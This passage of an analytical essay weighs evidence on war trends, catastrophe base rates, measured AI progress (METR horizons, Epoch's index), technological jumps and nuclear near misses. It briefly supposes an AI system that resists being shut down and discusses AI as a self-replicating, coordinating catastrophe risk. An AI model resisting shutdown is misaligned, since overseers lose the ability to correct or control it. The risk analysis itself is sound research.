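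They also used a Bayesian method to estimate the probability of a decline. For wars of all sizes, it was 91% with a prior based on 1800–1950 and 79% with one based on 1900–1950. The second figure is lower because the first half of the twentieth century had fewer wars than the nineteenth, though much deadlier ones.

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare different things.

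| Study | Wars included | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 interstate wars | Quiet and violent stretches anywhere in the record | No clear change |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 interstate wars | Sizes before and after the best-fitting date | Change most likely in 1950 |
| Fagan and colleagues | Interstate, civil and other wars | Sizes, with any number of breaks | Several changes |
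| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional wars | Number of wars before and after 1950 | Clear slowdown, except for the deadliest quarter |

Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population, which grew about sevenfold between 1800 and 2010. Dividing roughly measures a random person's chance of dying in a war, and it makes the decline look stronger. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) uses this approach and, according to Spagat and colleagues, found at least a 66% probability that the risk of dying in battle fell after 1947. Clauset objects that the division almost guarantees a decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Both measures are reasonable, but total deaths and the deadliest quarter of wars matter most to someone worried about the largest possible catastrophe, and the evidence of a decline is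 weakest for those.

### "No change detected" and "nothing changed"

A failure to find a change is easy to overinterpret. Clauset told Pacific Standard that nuclear weapons have "evidently not changed either the onset rate of new wars" or their sizes. In his chapter, he writes more carefully that the analysis can't rule out a change, but that any change can't have been dramatic.

Spagat and colleagues calculated how often their test would detect a real slowdown in the rate of wars after 1950. For the deadlier half of wars, it would miss a 30% slowdown more than half the time. It would probably miss a slowdown of 10% or 20% even among wars as frequent as those of the nineteenth century. A policy that prevented one war in five would be a great success, but its effect might still be undetectable two generations later.

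A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the same record favours one hypothesis over another, instead of giving a yes or no. Five large wars in 64 years are about 5.6 times as probable if the rate halved after 1939 as if it stayed at one every 6.2 years. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should end up about 85% confident in the halving, even though a test at the usual significance level would not detect a change. But before 1914 there was only one large war every ten years. At that rate 6.4 would be expected in 64 years, so the five that occurred suggest hardly any change. The record of large wars therefore gives moderate support to a decline from the rate over the whole period before 1940 and almost none to a decline from the nineteenth-century rate, at least in the data that Clauset used.

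### How often catastrophes have happened

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters to estimate a general base rate of catastrophes. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of the people alive at the time. Of these, 17 killed at least 1% in less than a decade (eight famines, five wars and four epidemics).

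Eleven of the strict catastrophes happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. If they arrive at random at a constant rate, eleven events are compatible with a rate of about 1% to 4% a year. Steinhardt found that the frequency of these catastrophes was roughly proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of people killed. An event that kills 10% of humanity should therefore be a tenth as frequent, at 0.2% a year, which gives about a 5% chance over 25 years. That rate implies only about one such event since 1500, so the 5% estimate depends heavily on the 1/*r* relationship.

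Steinhardt warns that the lists probably omit older disasters, because the rate appears to jump in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better technology should have made rarer. In his tests, the rate did not change significantly between 1500 and 1900. The period since about 1950 looks calmer, with only one famine and one major war listed for the second half of the twentieth century, compared with nine famines and five major wars for the first half.

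No technology has directly caused a catastrophe of this size, so Steinhardt doesn't think being a new technology puts AI much above the base rate. He looks instead at what past disasters have in common and adds a second reference class, the extinction of other species. About 34% of mammal species went extinct between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with about 4% expected at the normal rate, and human hunting was probably a major cause. From both classes he identifies three main groups of causes: very large natural events, self-replicating organisms that their victims have not adapted to, and coordinated groups of humans.

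He argues that AI resembles the last two because it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and probably learn to coordinate in larger groups than people can. He expects AI to add about 10 percentage points to the 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years.

The 5% comes from counted events, but the 10 points are a personal judgement, which Steinhardt says he will justify elsewhere. A list of disasters also can't show how dangerous a shared feature is, because it leaves out the cases where the feature did no harm. Steinhardt explains that most predators and new pathogens do not wipe out other species. To turn the resemblance into a probability, we would need to know how many self-replicating, coordinating things have appeared and what share caused a catastrophe.

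### What a test for AI catastrophe would need

Tests like these need enough past events and a defensible model of how the events arise. The historical record contains enough wars overall, but barely enough large ones. AI has caused no catastrophe on Steinhardt's scale, so there are no events to test. Measurements of AI's progress are far more plentiful, so tests for an abrupt change in its pace have more data.

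Choosing a model is harder. A constant rate is at least plausible for two centuries of war, though experts still dispute it. For AI, a constant rate would mean that today's systems are about as likely to cause a catastrophe as those of ten years ago, which hardly anyone believes. If we assume instead that risk rises with capability, we have to choose how steeply, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check that choice against.

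Smaller AI accidents are common enough to count, but extrapolating from them to large ones is risky because the two may have different causes. Clauset's power law does not fit wars with fewer than 7,061 battle deaths, and he suggests that different processes may produce these smaller wars. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice and a system that resists being shut down may have even less in common than small and large wars do, so the first kind of failure could become less frequent every year while the second became more likely.

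## AI's measured pace against its own past and other technologies

Arguments about how fast AI is advancing rely mainly on two measures. One expresses ability as a length of time, and the other combines scores from many tests into an index.

### Time horizons

The first measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task the system should complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. AI systems are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system can work alone for two hours.

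METR uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a computer can mark. It hires professionals to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without a reliable human time, it relies on an expert's estimate or on the times of its own quality checks. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

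chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *β* is 0.6, a system with a 12-hour horizon succeeds four times in five on tasks of only about 70 minutes.

One curve has to fit tasks of every length, which can have odd effects on the longest horizons. When METR (2026) changed the results of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model to a perfect score on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on short tasks to fit, the curve became steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

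### What the choice of window does

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend, which depends heavily on the first year included. The last column of this table extrapolates from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to the date when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month. This is a simple extrapolation, not a METR forecast.

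| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The last two rows differ partly because their trends have different start dates. OpenAI's March 2023 release of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the November 2023 version had one of 3.6 minutes. A trend that starts in 2024 leaves out those flat months and keeps the rapid climb that followed.

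The measured pace also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. On the new suite, growth was seventeenfold a year for largely the same AI systems. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

Two months later, METR found a mistake in its calculation. A term in the fitting procedure penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. METR reports that removing the term lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. This hardly affects the trend, since lowering only the end of a two-year climb by 20% would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days to about 92.

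The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore change the result substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of five research-engineering tasks. Estimated lengths are also rough, with about 80% of them within a factor of four of the true value. In May 2026, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

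All this makes the exact horizon of a recent model doubtful, but not the rise itself. The horizon went from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to more than five hours for Opus 4.5, a roughly 8,000-fold increase that errors of a factor of two or four can't explain. In a note on the method's limits, one of its creators at METR (2026) makes a similar argument and treats the long-run slope as the main result. He also reports a colleague's warning that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it may have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

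### Epoch's index and the bend in 2024

Most AI systems have been scored on many standard tests, or benchmarks, but few on exactly the same ones. The research institute Epoch AI combines the scores into its Capabilities Index with a method from educational testing, which can compare two students who sat different exams if enough other students sat both. Epoch estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

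To see whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only the 17 that set a new record. It fitted two straight lines joined at a break, tried 5,000 dates for the break, and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared them using two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. The scores favoured the bend by 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. However, both scores treat the date of the break as a single parameter, even though Epoch chose it as the best of 5,000 candidates. The search for a turning point in the war data had the same weakness. Simulating histories with steady growth would avoid this problem.

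Epoch instead drew new samples from its real data, and a bent line fit better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of them. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but it doesn't show how often steady growth would produce the same result. Based on the samples, the later pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the break could have come anywhere between March 2023 and August 2024.

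The 17 points are also less independent than they look, because a few companies built most of the record-setting models, often on top of their own earlier models, and these companies hire from one another and read the same papers. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller acceleration, of 40% in October 2024, in METR's horizons. This gives some support, but both measures cover many of the same models and depend heavily on code and other work with checkable answers.

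A later Epoch AI study, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used a better test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI ability, checked each curve's predictions for the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. A flexible curve that fits the past closely therefore scores well only if it also predicts later results.

Progress accelerated on three of the four measures: the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests. A separate straight line for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, fit the data best. These models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

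The fourth measure, built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not trained their models for these conditions, but adds that it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect an acceleration with confidence.

### After the bend

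The faster pace then held roughly steady through 2025. On Epoch's index, the best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro eleven months later, or 12.7 points a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, says that anyone looking only at public models could still argue in late 2026 that the rate had not changed, apart from one step up with Anthropic's Mythos.

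Including unreleased models changes the estimate of AI's pace. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

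The choice of baseline also matters here, because some of the same months can count as fast in one comparison and slow in another. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Yet most of that period falls after Epoch's break, when progress across the industry was unusually fast compared with the years before.

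METR has also replaced much of its test suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays METR's findings that some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but that models did worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

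### Scales and yardsticks

A ranking of models can show that AI has improved, but measuring acceleration also requires knowing the distances between scores. If Epoch stretched the part of its index below the 2024 break by a factor of 1.85, every model would keep its rank and the bend in the trend would vanish. The ranking does not establish that the step from 110 to 120 is as large as the step from 140 to 150, so the claim that progress doubled in speed relies on the statistical model that sets the spacing.

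Equal multiples of time need not be equal steps in difficulty, although minutes and hours look like a safer measure because everyone understands a doubling of time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming equal steps. For AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

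The best models crossed the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so the shape of the scale may explain some of the apparent acceleration, but it does not explain all of it. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling about every 113 days. Both models were past the easy stretch, and this was still much faster than the long-run trend.

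People also choose measures on which they expect to see progress. A test that every model fails, or that every model passes, can't show a trend. According to METR, most benchmark developers, METR included, mainly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. If the developers guess well, these tasks will show rapid progress, but they won't cover abilities that nobody expected to improve soon.

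Training adds to this effect. Companies improve their models by rewarding correct answers to problems, which works best when a computer can check the answers. Such problems are also easy to include in benchmarks. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, although it says other domains have shown similar exponential trends from different starting levels.

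### Slower measures

Everyday use has grown more slowly. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms every two weeks whether they use AI. The share saying yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Over roughly the same two years, the longest time horizon increased about sixtyfold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

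The two figures are not directly comparable. A share can't exceed 100%, so it could not have risen sixtyfold from 3.7%. The survey also counts a firm that uses a chatbot once in two weeks the same as one that has automated half its work. Still, the comparison shows that a large gain in ability need not lead to a similar gain in use. In late 2025 the bureau also broadened its question from the production of goods and services to any business function, which immediately raised the share, so later figures can't simply be added to the earlier series.

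Some data from inside AI companies also point to slower progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Naam finds that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart implies. Four months is a short period, and only one company's data show the trend. The data are still a useful check on results from tasks written for automatic grading, because they cover work that somebody needed done.

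Evidence suggests that AI improved faster after 2024 than before on programming, mathematics and similar work, probably 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended work, and adoption has advanced more slowly than capabilities.

### Jumps in other technologies

Has AI progressed unusually fast for a technology? The research group AI Impacts looked for an answer in the history of sudden jumps, which it calls discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.)

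Nuclear weapons are an example. Explosives are rated by how much TNT would do the same job. AI Impacts found that the best explosives went from a rating of around 0.5 to around 2, or two doublings, in about a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons had a rating of about 4,500, which is about 11 more doublings and would have taken roughly 5,600 years at that rate. Using its full data, AI Impacts (2015) puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. If we assumed that explosives improved by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the same rounded figures would give three million years.

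AI Impacts checked 38 measures of technological progress and found ten events that clearly exceeded a century of earlier progress:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of structures
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, which count as two events
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a single span
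- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles high
- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles
- the ceramic superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, which worked at a much higher temperature than earlier materials

Another 53 events were smaller or less certain. About a third of the measures contained at least one large, clear jump. The group calls this figure a "loose upper bound" on the base rate for technology in general, because it picked trends that it thought might contain jumps.

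The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ships had been growing at a constant percentage each year. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in, had been growing at an ever faster rate. On a curve that fits this acceleration, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Experts who disagree about whether AI's growth is exponential or faster than exponential will also disagree about whether the next model is a surprise.

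No AI release has come close to a jump equal to a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018, nor in image recognition with AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the deep-learning boom. A language model would need a time horizon almost 400,000 times longer than the trend predicts to count as a ten-year jump at the long-run rate. The lack of large jumps is partly a result of measuring them in years of progress at a field's own past rate. A field that already moves quickly needs a much larger improvement to count as a ten-year jump, so a technology could outpace all others for fifty years without a single discontinuity.

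Changes in the rate of progress more closely resemble what happened in 2024. According to AI Impacts, 15 of the trends had at least one fairly sharp change of pace, and some were far larger than the near-doubling Epoch reported. Flight speed records rose by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 a year afterwards. The maximum temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year, then by 5.7. After the printing press, the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43. These trends use different scales, so the ratios are only a rough guide, but by this standard the 2024 acceleration is ordinary for a technology.

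### Forecasting from cost curves

Technologies usually improve without sudden jumps. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied 53 technologies, from chemicals to solar panels and computer hardware. The cost of each tended to fall by a roughly constant percentage a year, which was a few percent for some products and more than a third for transistors.

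Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by the technology's average rate plus a random shock. Forecasts go wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the forecaster has estimated the average rate from a limited number of years. In the simplest version, the typical error in the logarithm is

*K* √(*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

where *K* is the typical yearly shock, *τ* is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and *m* is how many years of data went into it. They tested the method by going back to each past year, forecasting from the data available then, and comparing the forecast with what happened. The errors for very different technologies followed the same pattern once they allowed for each technology's volatility. They also found that a shock in one year tends to carry over into the next, which makes the errors larger than this formula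 implies.

The formula can serve as a rough no-change model for AI. In the 3.4 years between GPT-2 in November 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, the time horizon increased about 88-fold. At that rate it would have increased another 37-fold by November 2025, but it increased 91-fold, 2.5 times as much as predicted. If growth in a typical year differs from the average by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, a 2.7-year forecast based on 3.4 years of data has a typical error of a factor of 2.4, almost exactly the size of the actual error.

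So a constant underlying rate with moderate shocks could have produced the observed climb. If yearly growth is normally much steadier than that, the climb is evidence of a real change. The factor of 1.5 is an assumption, and the models from before 2023 are too few to estimate the true figure. Epoch's test on later data and the known change in how companies trained their models are better evidence of acceleration.

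The calculation can't rank AI against Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, because hours of task length and dollars per watt have no common unit. The cost of doing a fixed task to a fixed standard would be a better basis for comparison.

### Is AI different?

AI Impacts reviewed the arguments for expecting a jump in progress near AGI and found none convincing enough to raise the probability much above the low historical rate of such jumps. Some people object to comparing AI with earlier technologies because they think it is unlike any of them.

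One argument for a sudden jump in AI progress is that once a company has built one capable system, it can run thousands of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and each new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. A second argument is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so finding it would bring most of the progress at once. But people have discovered many simple ideas before, and large jumps were still rare. A third argument is that humans achieved far more than other apes after a short period of evolutionary change, which suggests that small improvements near the human level have huge effects. AI Impacts answers that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and that human success may owe more to language and cooperation than to individual intelligence.

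The most important argument today is that AI, unlike a telegraph cable or a bridge, could speed up its own improvement by helping with AI research. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and rarely become strong enough to dominate events. It added that it would find the argument strong if someone gave a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or a quantitative model of one.

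METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence of roughly this kind. According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's current acceleration, though it called that number very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but the company's measured progress only roughly doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence and pointed out that faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor. There is now some evidence for the loop, but nobody knows how strong it is or how long it will last.

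Critics object that the argument for rapid change is compatible with every possible observation, so no observation supports it. Whatever precedent they offer, a believer can imagine a future system powerful enough to break it. If critics point out that electricity spread slowly, believers can reply that superintelligent AI will overcome the obstacles. When present systems fail to do so, believers can say that these are not yet the systems they mean.

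The opposite view, that progress is continuous, can become just as hard to test, because someone determined to find continuity can usually find a measure that shows it. Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were an advance in power per dollar. In the 1930s, measurements of the energy in an atomic nucleus would have been a better guide to the coming decade than a chart of explosives.

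The best answer to this version of the reference class problem is to ask which mechanism the precedent shares with AI. Firms have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and pay for AI just as they did for earlier technologies, so the history of electricity and computers is a good guide to adoption. It is a poorer guide to the speed of AI research, because no earlier technology did so much to improve itself. Anyone who exempts AI from the precedents should therefore name the mechanism and a measurement that would show they were wrong. If the mechanism is AI's role in improving itself, one such measurement would be whether progress keeps speeding up when computing power grows at a constant rate.

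### From speed to risk

The ten large jumps in technological progress identified by AI Impacts show that rapid progress is not always dangerous. Of the ten, only nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them created a new way to kill hundreds of millions of people. The steamship *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

Speed affects risk when safeguards take a fixed amount of time. Suppose a thorough safety study takes six months. If the time horizon doubles every 196 days, the newest system's horizon will be 1.9 times as long when the study ends as when it began. If it doubles every 89 days, it will be about four times as long, and the study will describe a system well behind the newest one. How dangerous this gap is depends on whether the study's findings still apply to the newer system and on what happens when a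 safeguard fails.

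## Near misses and imagined worse outcomes

Safeguards sometimes fail partway, and a count of disasters leaves those failures out. A *near miss* is an event that stopped short of a disaster it could plausibly have become. If near misses are common enough to count, and we know how likely each one is to go all the way, we can estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened:

yearly risk = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster

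The chance that a near miss becomes a disaster, here called the escalation chance, is hard to estimate. Ten near misses in fifty years imply a yearly risk of 0.2% if the escalation chance is 1%, and 2% if it is 10%. The ten safe endings are only weak evidence for choosing between these figures, since even an escalation chance of 26% would leave a 5% probability of ten safe endings in a row.

Counting near misses also takes judgement. Counting every false alarm on a radar screen produces a long list of events that each had a tiny chance of escalating, while counting only the times an officer reached for a launch key produces a short list of very dangerous ones. Both lists can give the same overall risk if the escalation chance used is the one for the events on that list. The estimate goes wrong when someone takes the count from a long list and the escalation chance from the most famous case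 on it.

### Accidents in steps

Engineers often estimate the chance that a failure will escalate into an accident by dividing the accident into steps and finding data for each one. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until July 2000, when a tyre burst on runway debris and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. Concorde tyres had been failing ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Data from other aircraft could have provided rough estimates of how often a leak leads to a fire and a fire to a crash. Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have led to Concorde being grounded before the crash.

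The example benefits from hindsight, because Hellman knew which sequence to analyse. Concordes had also lost parts of their rudders in flight, and the day before the crash Air France had found that four of its six had cracked wings. An analyst in 1999 would have had to assess all of these dangers. Even so, the tyre data were a better guide to the risk than the absence of deaths.

Hellman applies the same idea to nuclear war. He compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which heads means nuclear war. We can't learn much about the chance of heads from sixty-six tails in a row, but we can also look at how the coin landed. If it fell flat every time, it is probably weighted towards tails, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge first, heads is more likely than the run of tails suggests.

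Fires on other planes can supply missing figures for an aircraft, but nuclear war has no equally close comparison. Hellman suggests using failures of deterrence from before the nuclear age, such as the start of the First World War, and war games that ended badly. Both are weaker substitutes, because the leaders of 1914 did not face nuclear weapons and players in a war game know that nobody will die.

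### The submarine B-59

The best-known near miss is an incident from the Cuban missile crisis. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, left the Kola Bay in the Arctic for the Cuban port of Mariel. After President Kennedy announced a blockade of Cuba, the US Navy hunted the submarines without knowing about those torpedoes. It tried to keep each submarine under water until the batteries ran out and the crew had to surface.

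Valentin Savitsky commanded one of the four submarines, B-59, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, was also on board. In a 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov described temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and over 60°C around the diesel engines, too little drinking water, and sailors who fainted and then went back to work. The crews had unreliable contact with Moscow and got most of their news from American public radio. American ships dropped small explosive charges to signal the submarines to surface, and the noise echoed through them for days.

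Witnesses disagree about what happened on 27 October. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on B-59, gave his version in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. In his account, B-59 was still under water, and several men had collapsed from the heat and bad air. After an especially strong explosion, the exhausted Savitsky ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He shouted that war might already have started and that they would sink the Americans even if they died doing it. Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

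Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the crisis came after B-59 surfaced. In his version, reported by the National Security Archive (2022), American aircraft and ships startled Savitsky as he came up onto the conning tower at night. He thought they were attacking, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and nobody passed the order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

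Arkhipov's own account mentions neither a nuclear order nor his part in stopping one. He said that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower, blinded the men with searchlights and fired their cannons. Savitsky was too shocked to give any orders. When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft were firing past the submarine. Arkhipov added that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive by instinct after the first burst, and that once they were under water, nobody would have asked whether the shots had been aimed at them.

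The rest of the evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. A report the commanders drafted for Moscow in December 1962 left out the incident, and the public first heard of it from a Russian newspaper in 1995. Arkhipov gave his talk to rebut that article, so he had a reason to play down the danger.

Hellman suggests that, if the reports are correct, there was about a 25% chance that B-59 would have used the torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to use it. He reasons the same way about the 1999 crisis at Pristina airport in Kosovo, when a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. One of the two generals favoured the action, so Hellman starts with 50%. But two is a very small sample, and the officers' views were only part of what mattered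 on B-59, since in Ketov's version the outcome also depended on where a man with a signal lamp was standing.

Firing the torpedo would not necessarily have started a nuclear war either. The torpedo would have had to work, and the United States would have had to respond with nuclear weapons. If each step had an even chance, Hellman's 25% would fall to about 6%. These even chances are guesses, as any other figures would be.

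### Hellman's 1% a year

Hellman estimates the current risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, meaning between a third of a percent and 3%. He considers 10% a year probably too high, because the world has survived 66 years, and 0.1% probably too low, because it implies that present policies could continue for about a thousand years. At one crisis like Cuba every 66 years, that period would contain 15 such crises, and Hellman thinks at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

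His lower limit therefore depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and people who took part in it disagreed widely about that. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100. The table shows what different estimates imply if such a crisis happens once every 66 years.

| Chance that a crisis like Cuba leads to nuclear war | Yearly risk from such crises |
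|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy) | 0.015% |
| 6.6% | 0.1% (Hellman's lower limit) |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower figure) | 0.5% |
| 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) | 0.76% |

If Bundy is right, Hellman's lower limit is more than six times too high, unless other routes to war add a lot of risk. The frequency of crises is also uncertain, because one crisis in 66 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 12 years to one every 2,600 years.

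An earlier model of Hellman's, from 2008, has the same weakness. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes it as the product of four numbers: the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis (0.06), the chance that one becomes a crisis like Cuba (0.33), the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this grows into full-scale war. There are some historical data for the first two numbers but none for the others. Baum and colleagues say that Hellman put both of the others between 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5%. Hellman now recalls using 0.01 as the lower end for the use of a weapon, which would lower the bottom of the range to 0.002%.

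### Lundgren's odds and the Petrov alarm

*What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren 2013) gives the most detailed estimate of the chance that the Cold War would have ended in nuclear war. Lundgren averages Kennedy's and Bundy's opinions to get a prior of 21.3% for the Cuban missile crisis. He treats all the other crises combined as equivalent to one more Cuban crisis, then updates on the fact that none of them led to a major attack or invasion. This gives a 14.3% chance of nuclear war from a deliberate decision in a crisis over the whole Cold War.

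Mishaps, such as false alarms and accidents, contribute more. A mishap is dangerous when someone mistakes it for an enemy attack, so Lundgren weights each one by how easily that could happen. An ordinary mishap counts as one unit during a crisis and half a unit in calmer times. A false warning of incoming missiles counts as five, because leaders might have fifteen minutes or less to respond. The total is 100 units. Lundgren inferred most of the ordinary mishaps, since his model assumes eighty and the list he started from describes about twenty.

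Lundgren counts one mistake in those 100 units. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he had no hard evidence. Sunlight had triggered the alarm. Lundgren counts this as a mistake by the Soviet command structure, which had deployed error-prone technology and expected the officer on duty to pass the warning on.

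The estimated chance of nuclear war from mishaps during the Cold War is 34.9% with the Petrov incident and 14.6% without it. Including the crises raises these figures to 44.3% and about 27%. One incident therefore accounts for much of the estimate, and its classification is open to dispute. Someone who thinks the Soviet Union put an officer in that post specifically to catch false alarms could count the incident as a success.

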